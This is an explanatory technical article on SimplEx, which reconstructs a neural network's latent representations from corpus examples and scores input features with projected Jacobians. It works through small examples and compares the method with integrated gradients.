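# Jacobian-based feature attribution for latent-space reconstruction, compared with integrated gradients by pixel corruption

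## What does it mean to reconstruct an internal representation from examples?

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a score for each digit the image might show. In between, it computes lists of numbers. Each list is a latent representation of the input, and the space of all possible lists is the latent space. The numbers have no labels, so a person learns very little by looking at them. One way to interpret them is to reconstruct a new input's representation from those of examples the person already knows, then identify which features of those examples matter for the reconstruction.

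*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Qian and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of this kind called SimplEx. SimplEx first approximates the new example's representation with a mixture of representations from a corpus of known examples, then uses derivatives to score the individual features of the corpus examples. These scores are closely related to integrated gradients, an older and widely used technique. The paper compares the two by blacking out pixels, and the comparison depends on the mixture.

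### A network in two parts

SimplEx requires a network that splits as f(x) = l(g(x)). The encoder g maps the input x to the latent representation h = g(x) and can be arbitrarily complex. The output layer l must be linear, meaning that it multiplies h by a fixed matrix, so the output for a weighted sum of representations equals the same weighted sum of their outputs. Adding a constant is also allowed. Most classifiers meet this requirement if h is the last hidden layer and the final softmax, a function that usually turns the scores into probabilities, is left out. Crabbé and colleagues therefore explain the scores, from which the probabilities can be recomputed. An earlier layer would generally not qualify, because the computation that follows it is not linear.

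The main image example is a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Its encoder converts the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image into 50 numbers, and its output layer converts those into ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

Suppose one pixel becomes slightly brighter and the score for the digit 7 changes a little. The change in score divided by the change in brightness, for a vanishingly small step, is a partial derivative. The gradient of the score collects the partial derivatives for all 784 pixels. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes gradients as a measure of how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input. The latent representation h has 50 coordinates, each with its own gradient, and stacking these gradients gives the Jacobian of the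 encoder, a table with 50 rows and 784 columns. Each column belongs to one pixel and gives the direction in latent space in which h starts to move when that pixel brightens.

An attribution method scores the things that a model's output might depend on. Zhang and colleagues distinguish feature attribution, which scores the parts of a single input, from data attribution, which scores training examples by how they shaped the model. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider a network whose output does not change when a signal shifts sideways. Faithful feature scores should shift with the signal, while the scores of the training examples should stay the same.

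SimplEx scores both examples and features, but its example weights are not data attribution in the sense just given, because the corpus need not come from the training set. A doctor can fill it with patients from their own practice whom the network was not trained on, and a weight on such a patient cannot measure an effect on training.

### Why the mixing happens in latent space

The weights that best reconstruct a new input as a pixel-by-pixel average of corpus inputs may not reconstruct its latent representation, so this simpler method does not reliably explain the prediction. For example, take an encoder with one input and one latent coordinate, g(x) = x², and two corpus inputs, 0 and 2. Their midpoint is 1, and g(1) = 1, but the average of their representations is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

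After the encoder only a linear step remains, and there the weights survive. SimplEx therefore approximates the test representation h by

ĥ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

where h₁ to hₙ are the representations of the corpus examples and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Because l is linear, l(ĥ) is the mixture of the corpus outputs with exactly the same weights. If an example contributes 30% of the reconstructed representation, its output contributes with weight 30% to the reconstructed output.

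The set of all points that such mixtures can reach is the convex hull of the corpus representations. For three points in a plane it is the triangle between them, edges included. Let the corpus representations be (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). A test representation at (1, 1) lies inside the triangle, and the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 reproduce it exactly. A test representation at (3, 3) lies outside. No mixture reaches it, and the nearest point of the triangle is (2, 2), halfway between the second and third corpus points. The distance that remains, √2 or about 1.41, is the corpus residual:

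r(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖, the smallest distance from h to any point of the hull.

A residual of zero means that a blend of the corpus examples reproduces the input's latent representation exactly. A large residual means that no blend of them comes close to it.

The residual also limits how wrong the reconstructed output can be. Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021) prove in the paper's *Supplementary Material* that

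‖l(ĥ) − l(h)‖ ≤ ‖l‖ · r(h),

where ‖l‖ is the largest factor by which the output layer can stretch a vector. The proof takes two lines, since linearity turns the left side into the length of l(ĥ − h). In the triangle, let the output be twice the first coordinate plus the second. The true output at (3, 3) is 9 and the reconstructed one is 6, an error of 3. The stretch factor is √5, so the bound is √5 × √2, about 3.16. The guarantee runs in one direction only. Two representations can lie far apart and still produce the same output, because a layer that compresses 50 numbers into ten has to ignore some directions. A good match in output is thus weaker evidence than a good match in latent space.

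The same arithmetic has a longer history in economics. Abadie (2021) reviews the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened to a region or country without some intervention by taking a weighted average of others that did not undergo it. To study German reunification, the method builds a synthetic West Germany from Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%), and gives the other eleven available countries no weight. Before reunification, the synthetic country's GDP per head is 15,802 dollars, compared with 15,809 for the real West Germany and 14,817 for Austria, the nearest single neighbour. Abadie gives two reasons for requiring, as SimplEx does, that the weights be non-negative and sum to one. This prevents extrapolation beyond the available cases, and it typically gives only a few cases any weight, which makes the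 result easy to interpret.

Later work on language models uses related reconstructions. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) judges a small set of training examples by how well a linear combination of their loss gradients reconstructs a test example's loss gradient. *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* (2026) selects examples for a prompt by repeatedly matching the part of the query's representation that is still unexplained. The latter paper warns that "explanation" here means geometric reconstruction, not causation, and this also applies to SimplEx.

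### Finding the weights, and whether there is only one set

SimplEx finds the weights iteratively. It gives every corpus example a pre-weight, which can be any number and starts at zero. A softmax turns the pre-weights into non-negative weights that sum to one, so all examples start with equal weight. SimplEx then computes the squared error between h and the current mixture, summed over the latent coordinates. Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, adjusts the pre-weights to reduce this error, and the loop repeats. The square root of the final error is the corpus residual. When a user wants at most K examples in the mixture, an extra penalty pushes all but the K largest weights towards zero.

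The closest point ĥ is unique under the ordinary Euclidean distance, but the weights that produce it may not be. Crabbé and colleagues give a small example in which the third corpus representation is redundant because it lies halfway between the other two (h₃ = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂). The test representation h = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ then also equals 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₃. Both decompositions are exact, but each ignores an example that the other uses. Any weighted average of the two is also exact, so there are infinitely many exact decompositions.

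Every point of the hull has a single decomposition if the corpus representations are affinely independent, meaning that none of them equals a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to one. But a latent space with d dimensions can contain at most d + 1 such vectors. Both networks in the paper's precision experiment have 50 latent dimensions, which allows 51, so the corpora there, with 100 and 1,000 examples, cannot meet this condition.

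This is less of a problem for points outside the hull. Abadie and Shang (2026), in *Synthetic Control*, study the same projection and show that the weights are unique when the target lies outside the hull and the corpus points are in general position (roughly, free of accidental alignments). The closest point then lies on a face with no more corners than its dimension requires, so only one set of weights produces that point. Inside the hull, exact matches exist, often many of them, and choosing one requires a further rule. Abadie and Shang take the match whose contributing examples are, on average, closest to the target. SimplEx has no such rule, so its answer in these cases depends on where the optimiser starts and stops. The weights are therefore most open to doubt when the reconstruction is perfect. Even outside the hull, a corpus with many similar sevens probably allows quite different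 weightings that fit almost equally well.

### How close the mixtures come

Crabbé and colleagues tested on two tasks how well the mixtures approximate internal representations. For prostate cancer, they trained a small network to predict mortality from the records of American patients and drew a corpus of 100 patients. For MNIST, they used the digit classifier and a corpus of 1,000 images. Both corpora came from the training data, and the tests used examples outside it. They varied K, the number of corpus examples allowed in each mixture, and ran each experiment ten times, with a new network and corpus each time. Anyone can repeat the MNIST runs with the code Crabbé released as *SimplEx*, but the prostate data are private.

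R² compares the squared error of the reconstructions with that of always guessing the average test representation. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than that guess. SimplEx came close to 1 on both tasks and stopped improving at about five contributing examples. Output scores were mostly higher than latent ones, as expected when the output layer discards information. On MNIST, the published axes are marked only up to 0.98 for the latent space and 0.99 for the output, so the fit is very good but not exact.

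The main comparison methods mixed the K nearest corpus neighbours in latent space, either equally or with more weight on closer ones. They improved up to a small K and then got steadily worse, because each additional neighbour receives weight whether it helps or not. SimplEx can give unhelpful examples almost no weight. It is not surprising that SimplEx scored higher, because it searches for the mixture with the lowest squared error, and R² is calculated from squared error. Both neighbour mixtures are among the candidates it searches, since their weights are also non-negative and sum to one. The finding that five examples are enough to rebuild 50 numbers this closely is more informative.

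Crabbé and colleagues also tested influence functions, which estimate how much a training example helped or hurt a prediction. They turned the scores of the most helpful MNIST examples into mixing weights, but the resulting mixtures reconstructed the latent representations much less well than SimplEx did. Evidently, an example can matter for training without being useful for reconstructing a latent representation.

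The residual is calculated for each test example, rather than averaged over them like R², so it can flag individual inputs that the corpus does not cover. Crabbé and colleagues mixed 100 British with 100 American patients and ranked them by their residuals against an American corpus. The British patients, who were generally older and at earlier clinical stages, tended to have larger residuals, and SimplEx identified them more reliably than the neighbour methods did. In a similar test that mixed handwritten letters with digits, the neighbour methods did about as well as SimplEx. The residual can therefore help detect poorly covered inputs, but it is not always better than a simple distance to the neighbours.

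Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians a case in which a model predicted that a patient, called Joe, would die of his prostate cancer. SimplEx reconstructed Joe's representation as 66% Bill, who had died of the disease, and 34% Max, who had survived. Six of the clinicians agreed that the values of such weights are important, and nine agreed that it is important to know which feature makes two patients more or less alike. The weights don't show this, because Bill's 66% applies to his age, tumour stage and treatment together. Some of these features may move the representation towards Joe's, while others may move it away or have little effect.

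## How is each input feature scored by its effect on the reconstruction?

To divide Bill's 66% among his features, SimplEx gradually changes a baseline input into Bill, recording how far and in which direction each feature moves the latent representation. Crabbé and colleagues choose baselines with as little information as possible: a black image for MNIST and, for prostate cancer, a patient with the average value for every feature.

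Call the baseline input x₀ and its latent representation h₀ = g(x₀). If the mixture reproduces the test representation h exactly, subtracting h₀ from both sides gives

h − h₀ = w₁(h₁ − h₀) + w₂(h₂ − h₀) + … + wₙ(hₙ − h₀),

because the weights sum to one. The left side is the total shift from the baseline to the test example. Each term on the right is the shift from the baseline to one corpus example, multiplied by that example's weight. SimplEx can therefore analyse the corpus examples one at a time and combine the results afterwards.

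### The integrated Jacobian

Let xₖ be one of the corpus examples. The straight line from the baseline to xₖ consists of the points

x₀ + t(xₖ − x₀), with t running from 0 to 1.

For an MNIST digit, moving along this line fades the image in from black, and at t = 0.5 every pixel has half its final brightness. The encoder maps each point on the line to a latent representation, and these representations trace a path from h₀ to hₖ. The path is usually curved because the encoder is nonlinear.

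A small made-up encoder shows how this works. It has two input features, a and b, and two latent coordinates:

g(a, b) = (a + 2b, a² − b).

The baseline (0, 0) has the latent representation (0, 0), and the corpus example (2, 1) has the representation (4, 3). On the line between these two inputs, the point (2t, t) has the latent representation (4t, 4t² − t). Its second coordinate falls below zero and then climbs to 3.

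Now take a very short step along the line, from t to t + δt. Feature i changes by (xₖᵢ − x₀ᵢ)δt, where xₖᵢ and x₀ᵢ are its values in the corpus example and the baseline. This moves the latent representation by the same amount times ∂g/∂xᵢ, the column of the Jacobian that belongs to feature i. Over such a short step the movements due to the different features simply add up. Summing feature i's movements over the whole line gives its integrated Jacobian:

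jₖᵢ = (xₖᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × the average of ∂g/∂xᵢ along the line.

The average is the integral ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ dt, with the derivative evaluated at x₀ + t(xₖ − x₀). It is a vector with one coordinate per latent dimension, so each pixel of an MNIST digit receives 50 numbers. This extends integrated gradients from a single output to the whole latent representation.

In the small example, the derivative with respect to a is (1, 2a). On the line this equals (1, 4t), which averages to (1, 2). Feature a changes by 2, so its integrated Jacobian is (2, 4). The derivative with respect to b is (2, −1) everywhere, and b changes by 1, so its integrated Jacobian is (2, −1). The two vectors add up to (4, 3), the shift from the baseline to the corpus example. The averaging is essential because the derivatives at the baseline alone would give a total of (4, −1), and those at the corpus example alone would give (4, 7).

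A feature with the same value in the baseline and the corpus example always scores zero, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out for integrated gradients. The black background of a digit therefore scores zero when the baseline is black.

The average also requires the derivatives to exist at almost every point of the line. Crabbé and colleagues note that networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, are differentiable almost everywhere. Crossing a kink in such a network at a single point does not affect the average. Lundstrom and colleagues require differentiability almost everywhere on the path itself, which is stricter because a line can run along a kink. For example, the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on the kink of max(a, b), so how the change is divided between a and b depends on the software's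 convention. The MNIST encoder contains max-pooling layers, which take maxima of this kind, so ties between neighbouring values could matter.

When features act together, the integrated Jacobian divides their joint effect between them. For example, if a latent coordinate is the product of features a and b, and both go from 0 to 1, each receives half of the change, although resetting either one to 0 would undo all of it. A feature's integrated Jacobian is therefore its share of the total change, which can differ from the effect of removing that feature.

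Several later papers use the same average for models that compare two inputs. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) applies it to text models that encode both inputs with the same network. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends it to CLIP, a family of models that score how well a caption matches an image. This paper calls the average alone the "integrated Jacobian" and multiplies it by the change in each feature afterwards. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses these attributions to predict where people look. It credits the integrated Jacobian to this line of work, although SimplEx had used the name for nearly the same quantity in 2021.

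### Projecting the movement onto the shift

Fifty numbers per pixel are too many to show in a heat map. SimplEx reduces them to one, the projected Jacobian, by keeping only the part of the movement that points along the shift from h₀ to h:

pₖᵢ = (h − h₀) · jₖᵢ / ‖h − h₀‖².

The dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. Dividing by the squared length of the shift makes the score a fraction of that shift, so a feature that produced the whole shift by itself would score 1. The formula is undefined if the test example has the same representation as the baseline, because the shift is then zero.

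Suppose the test input in the small example is (1.5, 1.25), which has the latent representation (4, 1). The squared length of the shift is 4² + 1² = 17. Feature a of the corpus example scores (4 × 2 + 1 × 4)/17 = 12/17, and feature b scores (4 × 2 − 1 × 1)/17 = 7/17. Both scores are positive, so both features move the representation towards the test example's side.

A feature's score can change sign when the test example changes. The integrated Jacobian depends only on the corpus example and the baseline, but the projection also depends on h, the test example's representation. For the test input (2, 0), whose representation is (2, 4), feature b scores zero because its movement (2, −1) is perpendicular to the shift. For the test input (3, 0), with representation (3, 9), it scores −1/30 because the same movement now points slightly against the shift. Crabbé and colleagues colour positive scores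 blue and negative ones red in their figures.

A score of zero can thus mean that a feature does nothing, or that it moves the representation only sideways. A high score can also leave out most of the movement. With the test representation at (4, 1), feature a moves the representation about 2.9 units along the shift and 3.4 units sideways, but the score counts only the 2.9 units. In an exact reconstruction, the sideways movements of all features, weighted by their examples, cancel out. One feature's sideways movement may be needed to cancel another's, but the projected Jacobian does not count it.

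### Why the score needs the example's weight

The projected Jacobian pₖᵢ measures how much feature i contributes as the input moves from the baseline to corpus example k. SimplEx gives that example a weight of wₖ in the mixture, so the feature's share in the whole mixture is wₖpₖᵢ.

We now add a second example, (0, 2), to the small corpus. Its latent representation is (4, −2), and the mixture 0.6 × (4, 3) + 0.4 × (4, −2) reproduces the test representation (4, 1) exactly. This gives the following scores.

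| Corpus example | Feature | Integrated Jacobian | Projected Jacobian | Share in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), weight 0.6 | a | (2, 4) | 12/17 | 42% |
| (2, 1), weight 0.6 | b | (2, −1) | 7/17 | 25% |
| (0, 2), weight 0.4 | a | (0, 0) | 0 | 0% |
| (0, 2), weight 0.4 | b | (4, −2) | 14/17 | 33% |

Weighting the scores moves the highest score from feature b of the second example to feature a of the first, because the mixture uses more of the first example. It doesn't change the ranking of features within an example, because they all have the same weight.

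The software Crabbé released returns each example's weight and its projected Jacobians separately, so a user who wants shares has to multiply them. If two sets of weights reconstruct h equally well, they generally give the same feature different shares.

### When the scores add up

The shares in the table sum to 100%. Crabbé and colleagues prove that this always happens when the reconstruction is exact, and that the weighted integrated Jacobians then add up to the whole shift. Both results are versions of completeness, the first for single numbers and the second for vectors.

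The proof starts with one corpus example. By the chain rule, the speed at which the latent representation moves along its path is the sum, over all features, of (xₖᵢ − x₀ᵢ) ∂g/∂xᵢ. Integrating this speed from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the sum of the integrated Jacobians. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, it also gives the difference between the end and the start of the path. Therefore

Σᵢ jₖᵢ = hₖ − h₀.

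Next, multiply by the weights and add up the corpus examples. Since the weights sum to one,

Σₖ Σᵢ wₖ jₖᵢ = Σₖ wₖ(hₖ − h₀) = ĥ − h₀,

where ĥ is the reconstructed representation. If the reconstruction is exact, ĥ = h and the total is h − h₀, which proves the vector result. For the second result, take the dot product of both sides with h − h₀ and divide by ‖h − h₀‖². The left side becomes the sum of all shares wₖpₖᵢ, and the right side becomes the squared length of the shift divided by itself, which is 1.

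Crabbé and colleagues assume at the outset that the approximation is good enough to treat ĥ and h as the same. Keeping them apart gives the general formula:

Σₖ Σᵢ wₖ pₖᵢ = (ĥ − h₀) · (h − h₀) / ‖h − h₀‖² = 1 − (h − ĥ) · (h − h₀) / ‖h − h₀‖².

Removing the second example from the small corpus again leaves only (4, 3), with weight 1. The test representation is still (4, 1), so the sum is now (4 × 4 + 3 × 1)/17 = 19/17, about 112%. The extra 12% comes from the part of the reconstruction error that lies along the shift.

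An exact reconstruction guarantees a sum of 1, but an inexact one can also give 1 if its error is perpendicular to the shift. A single corpus vector (3, 5) would give (4 × 3 + 1 × 5)/17 = 1, although its distance from (4, 1) is √17, as large as the shift itself. A sum of 1 therefore does not prove that the reconstruction is good, and the corpus residual r(h) is a better check. The sum differs from 1 by at most r(h)/‖h − h₀‖. With the corpus vector (4, 3), this limit is 2/√17, or about 0.49, well above the actual difference of 0.12.

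Projecting onto ĥ − h₀ instead of h − h₀, and dividing by its squared length, would make the scores sum to 1 whenever the reconstruction differs from the baseline. With (4, 3) as the only corpus vector, features a and b would then score 0.8 and 0.2. But the scores would describe the change from the baseline to the reconstruction, even if the reconstruction was far from the test example. SimplEx keeps the true test representation as its target, so a poor reconstruction can make the total differ from 1.

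### The algorithm and its cost

The direction of projection is fixed for a given test image, so SimplEx can project before averaging. At each point of the line, it needs only the gradient of a single number, the dot product of g(x) with (h − h₀)/‖h − h₀‖². It therefore doesn't need to compute all 50 coordinates of every integrated Jacobian.

The algorithm starts with a table of zeros with one row per corpus example and one column per feature. It then takes 200 steps. At step n, it places every example n/200 of the way from the baseline to its original values, computes the gradients there, and adds them to the table. After the last step, it divides the table by 200 and multiplies each entry by the difference between the feature's corpus value and its baseline value. The resulting table contains all the projected Jacobians.

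A sum over 200 points approximates the integral. In the small example, the average of 4t over these points is 2.01 instead of 2, so the integrated Jacobians add up to (4, 3.02) instead of (4, 3). Crabbé and colleagues found that more steps did not make the sum significantly more precise. Moeller and colleagues use the same evenly spaced points and note that the error vanishes as the number of points grows. The derivatives of the MNIST encoder change only at kinks along the line, so errors arise only in steps that contain a kink.

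Completeness offers a way to check the sum. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which considers integrated gradients for bank forecasts, recommends monitoring the gap between the total of the scores and the change they should explain. For SimplEx, the best place to do this is within each corpus example, where the unweighted scores should add up to

(hₖ − h₀) · (h − h₀) / ‖h − h₀‖².

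This holds whether or not the reconstruction is exact, so any gap must come from the numerical calculation. The total over the whole mixture is less useful as a check because it also changes with the corpus residual.

Most of the computation goes into the gradients. Neural-network software calculates them by reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which runs the network forwards and then works backwards from its output. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that, for a single output number, one backward pass gives the derivatives for all inputs, whereas forward mode needs a pass for each input. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, that means one backward pass instead of 784 forward passes. According to *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018), a reverse sweep takes no more computation than about four evaluations of the function.

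The paper's test of the scores uses a corpus of 500 MNIST images. At 200 steps per corpus image, explaining one test image takes 500 × 200 = 100,000 gradient evaluations. Processing the 500 images together at each step groups these into 200 large batches but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. Another test image has a different h, and therefore a different direction of projection, so the whole calculation must be repeated.

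The alternative is to compute the full integrated Jacobians once and store them. A full Jacobian needs one backward pass for each latent coordinate, so this takes 50 × 100,000 = 5 million gradient evaluations. Each new test image then requires only dot products between stored vectors and its own shift. Storing the Jacobians takes fewer gradient evaluations overall when there are more than 50 test images. For 100 images, it takes 5 million instead of 10 million. The stored table has 500 × 784 × 50 = 19.6 million numbers, or about 78 megabytes at four bytes each, which is small for a modern computer. It remains valid as long as the network, the corpus and the baseline do not change.

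A user who only wants shares in the mixture could use fewer evaluations, because an example with zero weight contributes nothing, whatever its projected Jacobians are. About five examples were enough to reconstruct the MNIST representations closely, so the user could limit the mixture to five and compute gradients only for those. This would take 5 × 200 = 1,000 evaluations per test image.

### What ten clinicians thought of the scores

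In the clinician study, Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians the weights and projected Jacobians for two patients, Bill and Max, and described the Jacobians as measuring how important each feature was for relating these patients to Joe. The clinicians then rated statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral. Nine agreed that it is important to know which features make two patients alike or different, five of them strongly, and one disagreed. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that the projected Jacobians are a crucial part of SimplEx's explanations.

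The study provides little support for that conclusion. The statement was about whether this kind of knowledge is important, so a clinician could agree without finding these particular scores correct or useful. Crabbé and colleagues showed every clinician the same single case, with no other feature scores for comparison. Even if the ten clinicians were a random sample, nine out of ten agreeing would be compatible with an agreement rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100% among clinicians in general. However, the clinicians did not simply approve of everything, since only four agreed that it is important to be able to choose the corpus patients, and five disagreed.

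Ratings of this kind are common. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many studies that measured usefulness by asking participants closed questions, and puts measures of behaviour in a separate category. In one of the behavioural studies, therapists agreed more closely in their assessments when they had AI assistance.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier research in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway. It also cites a radiography study in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on local features than with those based on prototypes. A comparable study of SimplEx would have clinicians judge cases with and without the feature scores, including cases the model gets wrong.

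Clinicians may also want something other than what developers expect. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), developers first gave clinicians a system that made predictions without explanations, to find out what they would ask. The clinicians wanted to compare its predictions with their own judgments, not the technical accounts of the model's inner workings that the developers had assumed they wanted. The team therefore considered showing which parts of a recording the model associated with higher risk, so that clinicians could rewatch them and decide for themselves.

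## How does this score differ from integrated gradients?

Integrated gradients also average derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input, but they explain a single number, such as the score of one class. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to identify which input features are responsible for a network's prediction. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, the method highlighted pixels that seemed to be lesions. For a chemistry network, it gave several atoms identical scores although they had different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

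### What integrated gradients guarantee

Let F be a function that turns an input x into one number. The integrated gradient of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from x₀ to x.

This is the formula for the integrated Jacobian with the single number F in place of the latent vector g.

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that reliably shows whether a poor result comes from the attribution method, the model, or side effects of altering the data. They therefore started from axioms, properties that any good method should have.

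The sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and F gives different results for them, that feature receives a nonzero score. The ordinary gradient can fail it. For example, a function might rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stay at 1 afterwards. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the function changes by 1, but its gradient at the input is zero. The integrated gradient averages a slope of 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying this average, 0.5, by the feature's change of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the function.

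An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Gradients satisfy this because of the chain rule. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two other attribution methods, replace derivatives with ratios of finite differences. The chain rule does not generally hold for these ratios, so the scores can differ between networks with identical outputs.

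Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x₀). According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this gives meaning to a score's size and sign. Completeness allowed Sundararajan and colleagues to report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's prediction score and all other pairs −3%. It also implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, the others score zero and that feature must receive the whole change in F.

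Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that the straight line is the only integration path that always gives equal scores to features that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that uniqueness results of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance. These results also take F as given, so the axioms cannot determine whether F should be a class score or something else. This choice separates the usual integrated gradients from SimplEx's scores.

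### From the integrated Jacobian to integrated gradients

Suppose F is the score of one class, so that F(x) = l(g(x)) with a linear output layer l. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the integrated gradient of feature i in corpus example k is then

IGₖᵢ = l(jₖᵢ).

In words, applying the output layer to a feature's integrated Jacobian gives its integrated gradient. The proof moves l outwards one step at a time. Since l is linear, the derivative of the class score with respect to feature i is l(∂g/∂xᵢ). The average of l over many vectors equals l of their average, and multiplying by the change in the feature can also happen inside l:

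IGₖᵢ = (xₖᵢ − x₀ᵢ) ∫₀¹ l(∂g/∂xᵢ) dt = l((xₖᵢ − x₀ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ dt) = l(jₖᵢ).

Differentiating the score removes any constant that the output layer adds, so l in this formula stands only for the multiplication by weights.

We can check this with the small encoder from the previous section, g(a, b) = (a + 2b, a² − b). Let the class score be twice the first latent coordinate plus the second. The corpus example (2, 1) has integrated Jacobians (2, 4) for feature a and (2, −1) for feature b, so the integrated gradients should be 2 × 2 + 4 = 8 for a and 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 for b. In terms of the input, the class score is a² + 2a + 3b. Its derivative with respect to a is 2a + 2, which averages 4 along the line, and a changes by 2, which gives 8. Its derivative with respect to b is always 3, and b changes by 1, which gives 3.

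The relation does not hold for class probabilities, because the softmax is nonlinear. This matters in practice because Sundararajan and colleagues define F as a function with values from 0 to 1 and show softmax scores beside their image examples. But their completeness result covers any real-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere, so the method works equally well on the scores before the softmax.

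The integrated Jacobian generally can't be recovered from the integrated gradient. The latent movements (2, 4), (3, 2) and (4, 0) all raise the class score by 8, so they have the same integrated gradient, but projecting them onto the shift to the test representation (4, 1) gives 12/17, 14/17 and 16/17. Crabbé and colleagues note one exception, a latent space with a single dimension. In that case l multiplies by one number, and dividing the integrated gradient by that number recovers the integrated Jacobian, provided the number is not zero. On MNIST, even the integrated gradients for all ten classes would give only ten equations for the 50 coordinates of a pixel's movement.

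The information is lost when l adds up the coordinates. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) instead divides a feature's integrated gradient among the hidden units through which it acts, and calls each unit's share its conductance. With a linear output layer, each share is the unit's output weight times the matching coordinate of the integrated Jacobian. For feature a, the shares are 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 4 = 4, and dividing them by the weights 2 and 1 recovers (2, 4). Lundstrom and colleagues also extend integrated gradients to internal neurons.

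### The same procedure with another target function

Nothing in the proof requires l to be the network's own output layer. Any fixed linear function of the latent representation will do. For a given test representation h, define

s(x′) = (h − h₀) · g(x′) / ‖h − h₀‖²,

where x′ can be any input. This function measures how far the representation of x′ lies along the direction from h₀ to h, and it rises by exactly 1 between the baseline and the test example. Applying integrated gradients to s on corpus example k gives

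(xₖᵢ − x₀ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ dt = (h − h₀) · jₖᵢ / ‖h − h₀‖² = pₖᵢ.

The projected Jacobian is therefore itself an integrated gradient, with s as its target function. For the test representation (4, 1), the small encoder gives s = (a² + 4a + 7b)/17. Averaging its derivatives along the line to (2, 1) yields 12/17 for feature a and 7/17 for feature b, the same projected Jacobians as before. The calculation for the class score used the same baseline, line and averaging, and differed only in its function, a² + 2a + 3b.

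If blacking out the pixels with the highest projected Jacobians damages a reconstruction more than blacking out those ranked highest by integrated gradients, the result supports s as a target function for that purpose, but it does not show that SimplEx has a better way of turning gradients into scores.

The identity also lets a programmer compute projected Jacobians with ordinary integrated-gradients software by wrapping the encoder in s. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, later built a similar wrapper from a different measure of latent similarity. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes methods called "integrated Jacobians" that let both texts in a comparison vary, so they score pairs of words, one from each text. SimplEx holds the test example fixed, so it needs only one score per feature of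 a corpus example.

The axioms of integrated gradients also hold for the projected Jacobian, but they apply to s. Completeness means that the scores of one corpus example add up to s(xₖ) − s(x₀), and sensitivity guarantees a nonzero score only if s changes.

Rescaling a latent coordinate and compensating in the output layer can change the projected Jacobians, but not the integrated gradients, which are implementation invariant. Suppose an engineer doubles the second latent coordinate of the small encoder and halves its weight in the output layer. The network computes the same class score for every input, and the integrated gradients are still 8 and 3. But the test representation is now (4, 2), and the integrated Jacobians are (2, 8) and (2, −2). The projected Jacobian of feature a rises from about 0.71 to 1.2, while that of feature b falls from about 0.41 to 0.2. The same edit is possible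 in the MNIST classifier, because doubling a ReLU unit's total input doubles its output.

The axiom still holds, because the edit changes g and therefore s. But two networks that agree on every prediction can have different projected Jacobians. This is reasonable for a score meant to describe one network's latent space, but a drawback for a user who cares only about predictions.

### The test example and the choice of class

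Projected Jacobians change with the test example because s contains h, so the software Crabbé released requires the index of a test example to compute them. The integrated gradients of a fixed class score depend on the corpus image, the baseline and the network, but not on any test image.

A corpus image of a seven with a bar through its stem has the same integrated gradients for the class "7" whether or not the seven in the test image has a bar. Its projected Jacobians can differ between those two test images, and if the encoder represents the bar, the corpus bar's pixels may well score higher for the test image that has one.

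A fixed class score takes less computation for the same reason. Integrated gradients for all ten classes take as many gradient evaluations as the projected Jacobians for ten test images, but the integrated gradients can be reused for every future test image.

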